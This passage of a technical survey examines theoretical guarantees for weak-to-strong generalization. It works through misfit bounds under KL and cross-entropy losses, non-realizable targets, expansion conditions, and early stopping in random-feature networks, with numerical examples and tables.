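In the last step, as in the step that produced √ε under squared loss, a small divergence can allow a much larger change in error. This step requires probabilities that stay away from zero, which developers can arrange by penalizing large weights. If every allowed probability is at least γ, the main error term in the proof is (1/γ)^(3/2)·√(c/(4k)). For two classes, γ = 0.1 and k = 100, the total error term is about 2.3. A model that always answers 50% has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so the guarantee is uninformative at these values. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's numerical calculations suggest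 a smaller constant for two classes, but that would only reduce the total to about 0.73. The constant also grows with the number of classes, since γ can't exceed 1/c. For 100 classes, (1/γ)^(3/2) is at least 1,000.

The floor on probabilities also conflicts with realizability if the true labels are certain. A model that can't assign any label a probability above 0.9 has an error of at least −ln 0.9 = 0.105 on every input.

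### The synthetic test with up to 100 classes

Mulgund and Pabbaraju adapted Charikar and colleagues' artificial tasks with pretrained representations to classification by using random softmax layers as targets instead of linear heads. They fitted the weak model's output layer with ordinary cross-entropy. They then trained the strong model's head, an average of k = 100 softmax layers, on the weak labels by minimizing the KL divergence with the strong model's output as the first argument.

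They repeated the experiment with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. The gain nearly equaled the misfit in every case, but the points scattered more with 100 classes. The extra scatter fits the theory's prediction, since √(c/k) is 0.14, 0.32, 0.71 and 1 for these four cases. The scatter is weak evidence for the exact rate, because other features of the task also change with the number of classes.

The agreement was much closer than the proof guarantees, even though the strong model used a learned representation rather than the ideal one, so its class may not have contained the target. The theorem applies only when the class contains the target, but this result suggests that the guarantee weakens gradually as the target moves outside the class.

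### A target outside the class

The identity for three points shows how gradually. For two classes, it gives

gain = misfit + E[(f* − s)·(logit s − logit w)].

In the single-input example, the strong model outputs 0.6 and the misfit is 0.0201 regardless of the target. The gain is linear in the target and falls by about 0.004 for every 0.01 decrease in the true probability.

| Target | Weak model's error | Strong model's error | ε | Gain |
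|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1927 | 0.0915 | 0 | 0.1012 |
| 0.6 | 0.0201 | 0 | 0 | 0.0201 |
| 0.59 | 0.0163 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0161 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | −0.0001 |

At 0.55, the weak model's error is 0.00501 and the strong model's is 0.00515, so training makes the model slightly worse. The strong model is already the best function in its class, and all of its error is ε. Under squared loss, the weak and strong models would tie, because 0.55 is halfway between 0.5 and 0.6.

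In the same example, the gain falls short of the misfit by about 0.28·√ε for targets just below 0.6. At a target of 0.59, ε is only 0.0002, but the shortfall is 0.0041.

A general bound for classifiers follows in the same way as the short bound for squared loss, although neither Mulgund and Pabbaraju nor Yao and colleagues state it. Let V be convex and let s minimize KL(s‖w). Splitting f* − s into f_V − s and f* − f_V leaves one part that is at least zero and another that the Cauchy–Schwarz and Pinsker inequalities can bound:

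gain ≥ misfit − L·√(ε/2).

Here L is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits, which a developer can measure without true labels. In the example L is 0.405, so the bound guarantees an improvement if ε is below 0.0049. With the target 0.55, ε is just over this limit.

Very confident weak labels make L large. If the weak model outputs a probability of one in a million and the strong model outputs 0.1, their logits differ by 11.6. An ε that would hardly matter in the example could then cancel much more of the misfit.

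### Yao and colleagues' version of the relaxed theorem

In their relaxed theorem, Yao and colleagues treat a model's outputs over all inputs as a single distribution by rescaling them to integrate to 1 over the whole input space. Doubling every output therefore leaves the distribution unchanged.

Their Theorem 3 assumes a convex class that contains the target, and again puts the strong model first in training. It has the familiar conclusion that the gain is at least the misfit. Theorem 4 drops realizability. With unlimited weak labels, it becomes

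KL(f*‖s) ≤ KL(f*‖w) − KL(s‖w) + O(√ε),

and a finite sample adds terms that shrink as the sample grows. The theorem as displayed omits the O(√ε) term, but the single-input example confirms that it belongs there. Its two class probabilities can equally well be the rescaled outputs for two inputs, and the shortfall of 0.28·√ε then contradicts the displayed version.

The single-input example also violates the triangle inequality, since KL(0.8‖0.5) is 0.193, while KL(0.8‖0.6) and KL(0.6‖0.5) add up to only 0.112. The exact sum that Yao and colleagues use instead is, for any model m,

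KL(f*‖m) = ε + KL(f_V‖m) + ∫(f* − f_V)·ln(f_V/m) dx.

They apply this to the strong and weak models and bound the two integrals separately. By Pinsker's inequality, the total absolute difference between f* and f_V is of order √ε. The logarithm could still be arbitrarily large, so they assume all outputs lie between some γ > 0 and 1, which keeps the logarithm's absolute value below 1/γ. Each integral is then of order √ε.

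Subtracting one sum from the other first would give a tighter bound, because the two ε terms cancel and the integrals combine into one containing ln(s/w). The bound then depends on how much the strong and weak models disagree, as in the classifier bound above, rather than on how far each is from f_V.

The floor γ is a strong assumption because outputs that are all at least γ can integrate to 1 only if the input space has a volume of at most 1/γ. Normally distributed inputs, which Yao and colleagues use in their experiments, violate this condition because they can take any value. Unrestricted linear heads can also produce negative outputs, for which the divergence is undefined.

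### Results for both orders

Yao and colleagues also studied the ordinary order, with the weak model first in training. In this version they measure a model's error as KL(model‖f*), with the target second. Their class is convex in outputs instead of logarithms, so the argument for a single softmax layer does not apply, and they need an extra condition:

∫(s − w)·(f*/s − 1 − ln(f*/s)) dx ≤ 0.

The second factor is never negative and grows as the ratio of target to strong model moves away from 1. The condition therefore tends to hold if the strong model's output is below the weak model's wherever that ratio is far from 1. Checking the condition requires knowing the target, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it need not hold in general.

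In the synthetic tests, the gains also clustered around the misfits for the ordinary order, with the ideal, pretrained and perturbed representations.

This doesn't show that the extra condition is unnecessary, because they did not report whether it held. A simpler explanation may be that the models were close to each other. When p and q are close, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are both approximately the same weighted squared distance, so the squared-loss geometry applies to either order. The plots also don't show ε, so we can't use them to test the √ε rate.

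### Other divergences

KL divergence is also an f-divergence. An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. Other examples are total variation and squared Hellinger distance. Most f-divergences are not Bregman divergences, so the Pythagorean argument does not apply to them.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a weaker result for this family in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*. The strong model's error differs from the weak model's by at most a constant times √misfit. The theorem assumes neither realizability nor convexity, but it bounds only the size of the difference, so it doesn't guarantee that the strong model has the lower error. When the misfit is measured on a training sample of n weak labels, the bound has additional terms of order n^(−1/4).

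For cross-entropy, the gain is the average of ln(s/w), weighted by the target's probabilities. If both models' probabilities are all at least γ, this logarithm is at most |s − w|/γ in absolute value, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the gain or loss to √(misfit/2)/γ. In the single-input example, γ is 0.4, so the limit is 0.25, while the actual gain is 0.101 when the target is 0.8.

Under realizability and convexity, the gain in cross-entropy therefore lies between the misfit and a multiple of its square root. Without realizability, only the square-root bound on the size of the change remains, so a small misfit implies that training changed the error little, but not whether the error rose or fell.

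They also compared losses by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to recognize which of two responses people preferred. With unaltered weak labels, reverse KL, which takes the strong model as its first argument, was somewhat more likely than not to beat cross-entropy. When they inverted 10% to 40% of the weak labels, squared Hellinger distance held up best, although no misfit theorem of the kind above supports it.

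## Guarantees that do not assume the target is in the class

The bounds so far assume the target is in or near the class, and most also assume the class is convex. Three other results assume neither. Yao and colleagues bound how far a strong model's error can be from its supervisor's, and Xu and colleagues average over the supervisors that training could have produced. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relies on similarities between the inputs that a weak model labels correctly and those it mislabels.

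### A limit on the change in error

Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues concerns classifiers whose error is KL divergence. It states that

|KL(f*‖s) − KL(f*‖w)| ≤ C·√KL(w‖s), with C = (√2/γ)·ln(1/γ).

All three divergences are averages over inputs, and γ is the smallest probability that either model assigns to any category. The misfit takes the weak model as its first argument, as in ordinary training. The theorem holds for any target, any shape of class and any training method.

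The published proof has a gap, because it uses an inequality that holds for a single function but puts a different function on each side. The statement is still correct, since the argument at the end of the previous section gives the same bound with a smaller constant, 1/(√2·γ), for either order of the misfit. For γ = 0.1, that constant is 7.1, compared with 32.6 for the published one. With a misfit of only 0.01, even the smaller constant allows the error to rise or fall by 0.71, which is more than the cross-entropy of a two-category model that always answers 50%.

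The bound applies equally to gains and losses. In the single-input example from the previous section, a misfit of 0.020 goes with a gain of 0.101 if the true probability is 0.8 and a loss of 0.142 if it is 0.2.

An argument of this kind cannot guarantee improvement, because it holds for any two models, whether or not one learned from the other, and swapping them turns any gain into a loss of the same size. Under squared loss, the corresponding result is the triangle inequality, which implies that the two models' root-mean-square errors differ by at most √misfit.

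Yao and colleagues note that training reduces the misfit, and that a very small misfit leaves no room for a large improvement. They tested this by using GPT-2-Base to supervise larger GPT-2 models on identifying which of two responses people had judged more harmless. Accuracy fell as they trained the models for more epochs to match the weak labels more closely. The largest model, GPT-2-XL, dropped below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%, which they attribute to overfitting. The theorem permits such a drop, though it concerns KL divergence rather than accuracy.

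### The posterior mean teacher

A weak model is partly a product of chance, since its training examples are a random sample and its initial weights may be random too. Xu and colleagues therefore treat both w and s as random and study the average gain over many training runs. Their central object is the posterior mean teacher,

m(x) = E[w(x) | s].

One would construct m by averaging the weak models from all training runs that end with the same strong model s.

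Under squared loss, the derivation takes four steps.

1. For a fixed s and any function g that does not depend on w, the bias-variance decomposition gives E[d(w, g) | s] = d(m, g) + v. Here v is the variance of the weak model's output among those runs, averaged over inputs.
2. Setting g = f* shows that the weak model's expected error is d(m, f*) + v. Setting g = s shows that the expected misfit is d(m, s) + v. Subtracting one from the other removes v and leaves d(m, f*) − d(m, s).
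3. Expanding the square gives d(m, f*) = d(s, f*) + d(m, s) + 2·E[(m − s)(s − f*)].
4. Substituting this and averaging over s gives: expected gain = expected misfit + 2·E[(m − s)(s − f*)].

The last line is the exact formula for the gain from the realizable case, with m in place of w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

expected gain ≥ expected misfit − 2·√E[d(s, m)]·√E[d(s, f*)].

The subtracted product is the residual. If the strong model equals its posterior mean teacher, the residual is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit for every target, however far the target is from the class. The misfit then consists entirely of the variance v, so the strong model improves by discarding the weak model's random variation.

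The proof extends to other Bregman divergences, with the averages taken in transformed coordinates. For cross-entropy with two categories, the residual becomes

√E[(f* − s)²]·√E[(logit s − E[logit w | s])²],

and the misfit is KL(s‖w). Xu and colleagues also give an inequality for ordinary training, which minimizes KL(w‖s). There the strong model has to match the average of the weak models' probabilities instead of their logits. However, that inequality measures errors with the target second, so it too is uninformative when the true labels are certain.

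### How ε enters the residual

The second factor of the residual is the strong model's root-mean-square error, which is at least √ε for any model in V. The bound is therefore looser when the target is far from the class, unless the first factor is zero.

The two-coin example shows the effect. The strong model can again learn only multiples of u. The weak model is 0.6·u + (b + z)·v, where b is the same in every run and z has a fixed size but is equally likely to be positive or negative. The strong model learns 0.6·u every time, so the posterior mean teacher is 0.6·u + b·v, and E[d(s, m)] is b². The misfit is the same in every row of the table because b² + z² is always 0.25. The target is either (1, 0.1), with ε = 0.01, or (1, 1), with ε = 1.

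| Systematic part b | Guaranteed average gain, ε = 0.01 | Actual average gain, ε = 0.01 | Guaranteed average gain, ε = 1 | Actual average gain, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.15 | −0.83 | −0.75 |

In the top row, the weak model's response to v is pure chance, and ε does not affect the average gain, though it greatly affects individual runs. With the target (1, 1), the strong model's error is 1.16 in every run. The weak model's error is 0.41 when its response to v has the right sign and 2.41 when it has the wrong one. Training therefore leads to a loss of 0.75 in half of the runs and a gain of 1.25 in the other half, and a developer who trains one weak model gets only one of these outcomes.

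In the bottom row, nothing is random, so the posterior mean teacher is the weak model itself, and the inequality of Xu and colleagues guarantees a gain only if the misfit is more than four times the strong model's error. The short bound for convex classes has the same form but compares the misfit with ε, which is never larger than the strong model's error. At ε = 0.01, the short bound guarantees a gain of 0.15, whereas the inequality of Xu and colleagues allows a loss of 0.16. Their result is more useful when the class is not convex or the weak model's errors are mostly random.

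Xu and colleagues say their framework recovers Charikar and colleagues' theorem when the class is convex, because the extra term in step 4 then cannot lower the gain. But convexity guarantees this only if the target is also in the class. For example, with linear heads and the target (1, 0.1), the class is convex, but the extra term lowers the gain whenever b is positive.

### Can a developer check the condition?

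Besides objecting to convexity and projection, Xu and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming realizability without explaining why a larger student is usually needed. They address that question with a ridge regression example in which a sufficiently large student approaches its posterior mean teacher.

Outside such solvable examples, they acknowledge that the posterior mean teacher is "generally not directly computable". Estimating it would require many weak models that all led to the same strong model, but training a neural network repeatedly almost never produces the same weights twice. The misfit is measurable and is an upper bound on E[d(s, m)], but substituting it for E[d(s, m)] reduces the inequality to the non-random case.

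A variant in their appendix is easier to check. It replaces m with the overall average of the weak models and measures the misfit between strong and weak models from separate runs. A developer could estimate both by repeating the whole procedure, but would have to divide the true labels among several weak models. The match would have to be close, because even a mean squared distance of 0.001 to the average weak model would leave a residual of 0.025 if the strong model's error were 0.16.

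Xu and colleagues tested a related idea on Amazon product reviews. They fine-tuned several copies of a weak model on separate portions of the data, combined the copies' predictions and trained larger GPT-2 and Qwen models on the combined labels. These students had a lower test loss than students of individual weak models, mainly because their predictions varied less between runs. This supports the idea that averaging supervisors helps, but it does not show that a student of one supervisor comes close to its posterior mean teacher. The students' loss also came much more from bias than from variance, and averaging does not remove mistakes that all the supervisors share.

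### Expansion between correct and wrong labels

Lang and colleagues study shared mistakes directly. In their setting, each input has one correct category, and the weak model gives every input either a fixed label or none. They do not assume that the true classifier belongs to the strong model's class. They want to explain pseudolabel correction, in which the strong model has a lower error than the labels it trained on, and coverage expansion, in which it does well on inputs the weak model left unlabelled.

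The analysis treats each true category separately. Within a category, let α be the share of labelled inputs whose label is wrong, and assume α is below one half. Every input has a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of a text. The strong model is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to every input in its neighbourhood.

A set B expands to a set A with parameters c and q if, whenever a relevant subset U makes up more than a fraction q of B, the neighbours of U make up at least c times as large a fraction of A as U does of B. For pseudolabel correction, B contains the correctly labelled inputs and A the wrongly labelled ones. A subset is relevant if it consists of the inputs in B where some function in the strong model's class is both correct and robust.

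If the strong model is robust everywhere, the bound follows from three observations. Let p be the strong model's true error in the category, and let the misfit be the share of labelled inputs on which the strong model disagrees with the weak label.

1. If the strong model is right on a correctly labelled input, it is also right on that input's wrongly labelled neighbours, because it gives them the same answer.
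2. Expansion therefore sets a minimum for the share of wrong labels that the strong model corrects. This share is at least c′·(1 − p), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).
3. Every correction is a disagreement with the weak model, and so is every new mistake on a correctly labelled input. Counting both gives p ≤ misfit + α − 2α·(share of wrong labels corrected).

Combining the last two and solving for p gives

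p ≤ (misfit − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α).

If the strong model is not robust on a share ν of the inputs, the numerator gains a term 2c′αν. The theorem also requires that the share of inputs where the strong model disagrees with the weak label or is not robust be at most 1 − q − α. Without expansion, c′ is zero and the bound is misfit + α, which can never show an improvement.

### A small graph

Suppose a category has 50 equally likely labelled inputs in ten groups of five. In each group, the weak model labels four inputs correctly and one wrongly, so α = 0.2. The wrongly labelled input is a neighbour of the other four, and no input has neighbours in other groups. A robust strong model must therefore give all five inputs in a group the same answer. Any collection of groups contains the same fraction of the correctly labelled inputs as of the wrongly labelled ones, so c = 1 and the bound simplifies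 to (misfit − 0.2)/0.6.

If the class contains the true classifier, training selects it, because a correct answer on a group disagrees with only one label in five, while a wrong answer disagrees with four in five. If the strong model's features cannot distinguish some of these groups from larger groups in another category, the true classifier is outside the class, and training gives the smaller groups the wrong answer.

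| Groups the strong model gets wrong | Misfit | Weak model's error | Strong model's error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With one group wrong, the problem is not realizable, but the strong model still halves the weak model's error. The missing classifier increases the misfit, which the developer can measure. Here a larger misfit goes with a smaller gain, the reverse of the pattern under squared loss. Correcting every wrong label produces a misfit of exactly 0.20, and any further disagreement with the weak model comes from new mistakes.

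The groups need not all be so well connected. Suppose that in five of them the wrongly labelled input has no neighbours, and the strong model copies those five labels but gets everything else right. The misfit and the true error are both 0.10. Taking q = 0.7 means that only collections of at least eight groups count. The worst such collection contains all five disconnected groups and three connected ones, so its neighbours include three of the ten wrongly labelled inputs and c is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The bound is 0.155, which still guarantees an improvement over 0.20.

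Coverage expansion works similarly. If the unlabelled inputs expand to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones with the same c, the strong model's error on the unlabelled inputs is at most

max(q, (misfit − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))),

plus (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) times the share of them on which it is not robust. The theorem applies if that share plus the misfit is below c(1 − q − α). In the original graph, suppose each group also has one unlabelled input that is a neighbour of all its other members. With one group wrong, the bound is (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.10, which is exactly the strong model's error on the unlabelled inputs. A simpler version of the theorem assumes expansion only to the correctly labelled inputs, and gives 0.26/0.8 = 0.325.

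A model violates full robustness if it labels even one paraphrase of an input differently. Lang and colleagues therefore prove versions of their guarantees for models that agree with most neighbours of most inputs. These versions instead require that the expansion not depend on a few rare neighbours.

### Measuring expansion in film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested these conditions on film reviews from IMDb. Their weak model was a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gives no label. The rule labels only 6% of reviews. The strong model was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model.

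To find neighbours, they paraphrased reviews without using either word, which produced unlabelled reviews. They then had GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence to include the word matching the review's true sentiment, which turned a wrongly labelled review into a correctly labelled neighbour. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that seemed to have changed sentiment.

Finding the worst-expanding set exactly is intractable, so they trained the strong model five times on random subsets of the labelled reviews and took the lowest expansion they observed. They also proved that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of expansion if the strong model's class has a small VC dimension, whether or not the class contains the true classifier. The table gives their results, with the highest misfit and error from the five runs.

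| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from correct to wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Weak model's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Misfit | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on strong model's error, labelled reviews | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Strong model's error, labelled reviews | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Bound on strong model's error, unlabelled reviews | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Strong model's error, unlabelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.29 |

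The bound correctly predicts that the strong model improves on the rule for labelled negative reviews. It does not predict an improvement for positive reviews, where the strong model was less accurate than the rule in its worst run but averaged 69.1% over the five runs, against 67.1% for the rule.

These bounds leave out the term for inputs on which the strong model is not robust. With that term included, the bound for labelled negative reviews would stay below the rule's error even if a quarter of them were non-robust, but the bound for unlabelled negative reviews is much more sensitive. Their measured expansion to correctly labelled reviews was only 0.16, and the theorem would not have applied if it had been 0.13. At an expansion of 0.16, each percentage point of non-robust reviews adds about four points to the bound.

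A small distance from target to class does not ensure a good result. Lang and colleagues also trained a second student, a classifier that sees only which words a review contains. Trained on true labels, it reached 84.9% accuracy, not far below the SentenceBERT classifier's 89.4%. Trained on the weak labels, it reached 50.1%, while the SentenceBERT classifier reached 81.8%. The word-based classifier could reproduce the rule exactly from two words, so it copied every error and classified all the unlabelled reviews as negative.

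### The cost of each assumption

The three results require different kinds of evidence.

| Result | Replacement for realizability | Guarantee | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Minimum output probability γ | Limit on the change in error, in either direction | The two models and unlabelled inputs |
| Xu and colleagues | Strong model close to its posterior mean teacher | Average gain over training runs | No direct check; repeated training for the variant |
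| Lang and colleagues | Expansion and robustness | Limit on the strong model's error in each category | True labels and a way to generate neighbours |

Li and Cai's pair of targets explains part of this pattern, since no check without true labels could guarantee a gain for the weak model in that example. The theorem of Yao and colleagues needs no true labels, but it does not determine whether the change is positive or negative. The condition of Xu and colleagues does not depend on the target either, yet it guarantees a gain because the gain is averaged over weak models. In Li and Cai's example, the average gain would be 1 for both targets if the weak model's response to the third coin were equally likely to be 1 or −1.

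Expansion depends on which weak labels are wrong, so it can establish a gain for a single weak model. But a developer who knows which labels are wrong in a random sample of inputs could measure the strong model's error on that sample directly, with far less work. Lang and colleagues present their procedure for checking expansion as a test of whether the theory describes real data, not as a tool for developers. Robustness is easier to use in practice because checking whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases requires no true labels. Lang and colleagues suggest training strong models to fit the weak labels while remaining as robust as possible.

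## Enlarging the strong model's class

A developer who suspects that the target lies outside V can give the strong model more features. This can bring the class closer to the target, but it also lets the strong model fit more of the weak model's errors. If V₂ contains V₁, moving from V₁ to V₂ cannot increase the smallest distance from the class to the target or to the weak model, so neither ε nor the minimum misfit can rise. Whenever the short bound, misfit − 2√(misfit·ε), guarantees a gain, a lower ε strengthens the guarantee and a lower misfit weakens it.

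### Which added directions help

For linear classes, the exact gain formula shows which effect is larger. The gain equals the mean square of the weak model's error outside V, minus ε. Suppose the larger class adds a set of directions U that are uncorrelated with everything in V₁. Those directions move from outside the class to inside it, so the first term loses the weak error's share in U and ε loses the target's share:

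change in gain = (mean square of the target's part in U) − (mean square of the weak error's part in U).

Adding a direction therefore helps only if the target's coefficient on it is larger, in absolute value, than the gap between the target's coefficient and the weak model's. For example, take four independent coin flips, with coefficients (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0) for the target and (0.8, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for the weak model, whose error is 0.26. In each successive row of the table, the strong model can use one more coin.

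| Coins available | Target's share in the new coin | Weak error's share in the new coin | ε | Misfit | Strong model's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |

The gain is highest with two coins, when the target is still slightly outside the class. The third coin makes the problem realizable but cuts the gain by almost half. With true labels, adding that coin would have reduced the strong model's error from 0.01 to zero. Once the class contains the target, the target's share in any new direction is zero, so further additions cannot raise the gain.

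In the limit, V contains every function, so ε and the misfit are both zero and the strong model reproduces the weak model exactly. The misfit theorem still holds, but it guarantees only a gain of at least zero. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object to the misfit theorems on these grounds. They argue that a student that cannot express its teacher's function may just have a different inductive bias, rather than being a stronger model.

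### The Bayesian form of the worry

Demski's (2025) blog post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, which has the same title as the paper by Burns and colleagues, describes the problem in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict the data best. If a strong learner's hypotheses include the weak model, enough weak labels should lead it to imitate the weak model, including its errors.

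Demski first replies that a strong learner can have every hypothesis the weak model has and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose the weak model gives equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. Labels sampled one at a time from this model look like fair coin flips. A strong learner with the same two hypotheses, and many others, may have no hypothesis for a fair coin. Demski compares imitating the weak model to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console.

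A reader objected that under either hypothesis the weak model would produce only heads or only tails, never a mixed sequence. Demski replied that the flips stand for separate samples from a language model, and gave an example in which 90% of the weak model's samples are aligned with what its developers want and 10% are not. A learner with only an "aligned" and a "misaligned" hypothesis will choose "aligned" as the better fit. This class isn't convex, and adding the 90–10 average of the two hypotheses would let the learner copy the weak model.

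The second reply concerns the prior. Burns and colleagues expected pretraining to give the strong model a head start. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, compares this head start to regularization. In its view, the strong model's prior favours the truth, even though the labels favour the weak model's heuristics.

With unlimited labels, a prior only delays imitation. In the 90–10 example, suppose the "aligned" hypothesis predicts an aligned answer 99% of the time, and the prior favours it over the 90–10 hypothesis by a million to one. On average, each sample shifts the log-odds by 0.144 towards the 90–10 hypothesis. The prior's advantage is 13.8 in log-odds, so about 96 samples cancel it.

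Demski accepts that a strong enough learner with enough weak labels will imitate, and proposes to limit the labels' influence. Each label would shift the odds by a limited factor, and the shifts would shrink fast enough to keep their total bounded. With a cap of 10 on the total shift in log-odds, the million-to-one prior would outweigh any number of labels. The post does not define this total precisely or say how to choose the cap. Demski also concedes that the 90–10 example probably understates the role of gradient descent.

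### Early stopping

Medvedev and colleagues showed how gradient descent can preserve a gain even when the strong model could reproduce the weak one. Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer computes fixed random features of the input, so training adjusts only the output weights. The weak model has M features and learns from unlimited true labels, so its only error is approximation error. The strong model has infinitely many features, starts from zero, and learns from unlimited weak labels.

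The strong model's features determine a list of mutually uncorrelated functions, each with a learning rate λ. After training for time t, the strong model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the weak model's component along each function. Suppose that in the four-coin example the strong model can use all four coins, but λ is 1 for the first two and 0.01 for the other two. At t = 5 it has learned 99% of the weak model's response to the first two coins and 5% of its response to the others. Its error is 0.09, the same as if it could use only the first two. At t = 500 it has learned at least 99% of the response to every coin, and the gain has fallen from 0.17 to 0.003. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, also learns more of the components with larger λ. With unlimited data and a penalty η, it learns a fraction λ/(λ + η) of each component.

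This works only if the target lies in the fast directions. Medvedev and colleagues assume that the target is a combination of the first K functions on the list, all with nonzero rates. This assumption is stronger than realizability, which would also allow targets in the slow directions.

They proved two main results, where L is the weak model's error and the target has mean square 1.

- **ReLU networks.** The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree with only even-degree terms, to which a linear function may be added. With a suitable stopping time, the strong model's error is at most of order L/√M, up to logarithmic factors. The weak model's error falls no faster than M^(−1.02), so 1/√M is at most of order L^0.49, and the strong model's error is at most of order L^1.49.
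- **Linear networks.** The target depends only on a few high-variance inputs, and the many other inputs have low variance. The strong model's error is then at most of order L².

The exponent 1.49 requires more than 200 input dimensions and relies on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the errors would be the same if the functions on the list took Gaussian random values. The linear result does not need this assumption.

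In simulations where training stopped at the best time, the strong model's error was about 1.18·L^1.85 for ReLU networks and 1.12·L^2.03 for linear ones, where L is the weak model's error. For a weak ReLU model with an error of 0.5, the first formula gives a strong error of about 0.33. For both kinds of network, the gain over the weak model shrank when training continued for too long.

### The quadratic limit

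The square arises because the weak model's error is uncorrelated with its output, which holds when the weak model w is the best fit in its own linear class. Then E[w²] = E[w·f*] = 1 − L, so w is the sum of (1 − L)·f* and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target and has mean square L(1 − L). A strong model that keeps (1 − L)·f* and drops the entire remainder has an error of L². Early stopping can remove the remainder, but it can't restore the missing fraction L of the target.

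Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time does much better. Their bound has a short geometric proof.

1. The strong model s learns between 0% and 100% of each component of w, so E[s²] ≤ E[s·w]. This places s inside the ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to w.
2. The centre of the ball is w/2, and its radius is ½√(1 − L).
3. The root-mean-square distance from f* to the centre is ½√(1 + 3L). Subtracting the radius gives the distance from f* to the nearest point of the ball, so

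strong model's error ≥ ¼·(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾·L².

If the weak model's error is 0.1, the lowest possible strong error is 0.009. If it is 0.9, the lowest possible strong error is 0.65, so a weak model that has barely learned the task can't produce an accurate strong one. Training a chain of models, each on the previous one's labels, does not avoid the limit, since every model in the chain has an error of at least L²/4.

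This limit holds for any random features and any target, whether or not the strong class contains the target. But it requires that the weak model cannot reduce its error by scaling down its output. The earlier weak model (1, 0.64), whose student matched the target (1, 0) exactly, does not meet this condition, because multiplying its output by 0.71 would reduce its error from 0.41 to 0.29.

### Targets with several components

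Oliveira and Paquette's *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* showed in October 2026 that ReLU networks can also reach the quadratic limit. It replaced the random errors of both models with explicit formulas that should become exact as the input dimension D grows. For ReLU networks, this step again relies on Gaussian universality. The formulas closely matched simulations with up to 28 dimensions.

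The target for this result is a single spherical harmonic, one of the uncorrelated polynomials into which functions on a sphere can be decomposed. The strong model learns low-degree harmonics first. If the target has degree k and the weak model has D^α features, with α > k, the weak model's error is of order D^(k−α). If training stops at the right time, the strong model's error is of order D^(2(k−α)), the square of the weak model's.

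Results can be worse for targets that combine several degrees, because each degree has its own best stopping time. The table gives the orders of magnitude for three targets, each dominated by a degree-2 component.

| Additional degree-4 component (mean square) | Weak model's features | Weak model's error | Best strong error | Strong error as a power of weak error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D³ | 1/D | 1/D² | 2 |
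| Of order 1/D | D³ | 1/D | 1/D | 1 |
| Of order 1/D⁵ | D⁵ | 1/D³ | 1/D⁵ | 5/3 |

In the second row, the weak model has too few features to learn the degree-4 component, so its labels contain almost none of it. The strong model can't learn the component from these labels at any stopping time, and it improves on the weak model by at most a constant factor. In the third row, the weak model has learned both components. But by the time the strong model has learned the small degree-4 component, it has also copied degree-4 errors that the weak model made in fitting the main component.

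The strong model's class contains the target in all three rows, so realizability does not determine the size of the gain. What the weak model can represent matters more. Oliveira and Paquette proved that when α exceeds the target's highest degree k, the weak model has enough features to learn every component, and the strong model's error can be smaller by a factor of at least order D^(α−k), whatever the mix of components.

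Even an infinitely wide ReLU network of this kind can't express harmonics of odd degree above 1, because its features contain none. A component of the target with one of these degrees would make ε positive but leave the gain unchanged, since the weak model could not express it either.

### A limited number of weak labels

A strong model can also keep a gain when it trains to convergence without explicit regularization, provided it has few enough weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) proves this for linear regression, even when both models have the same class and training rule. Each model uses the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly. The weak model trains on noisy true labels, and the strong model trains on the weak model's predictions for new inputs.

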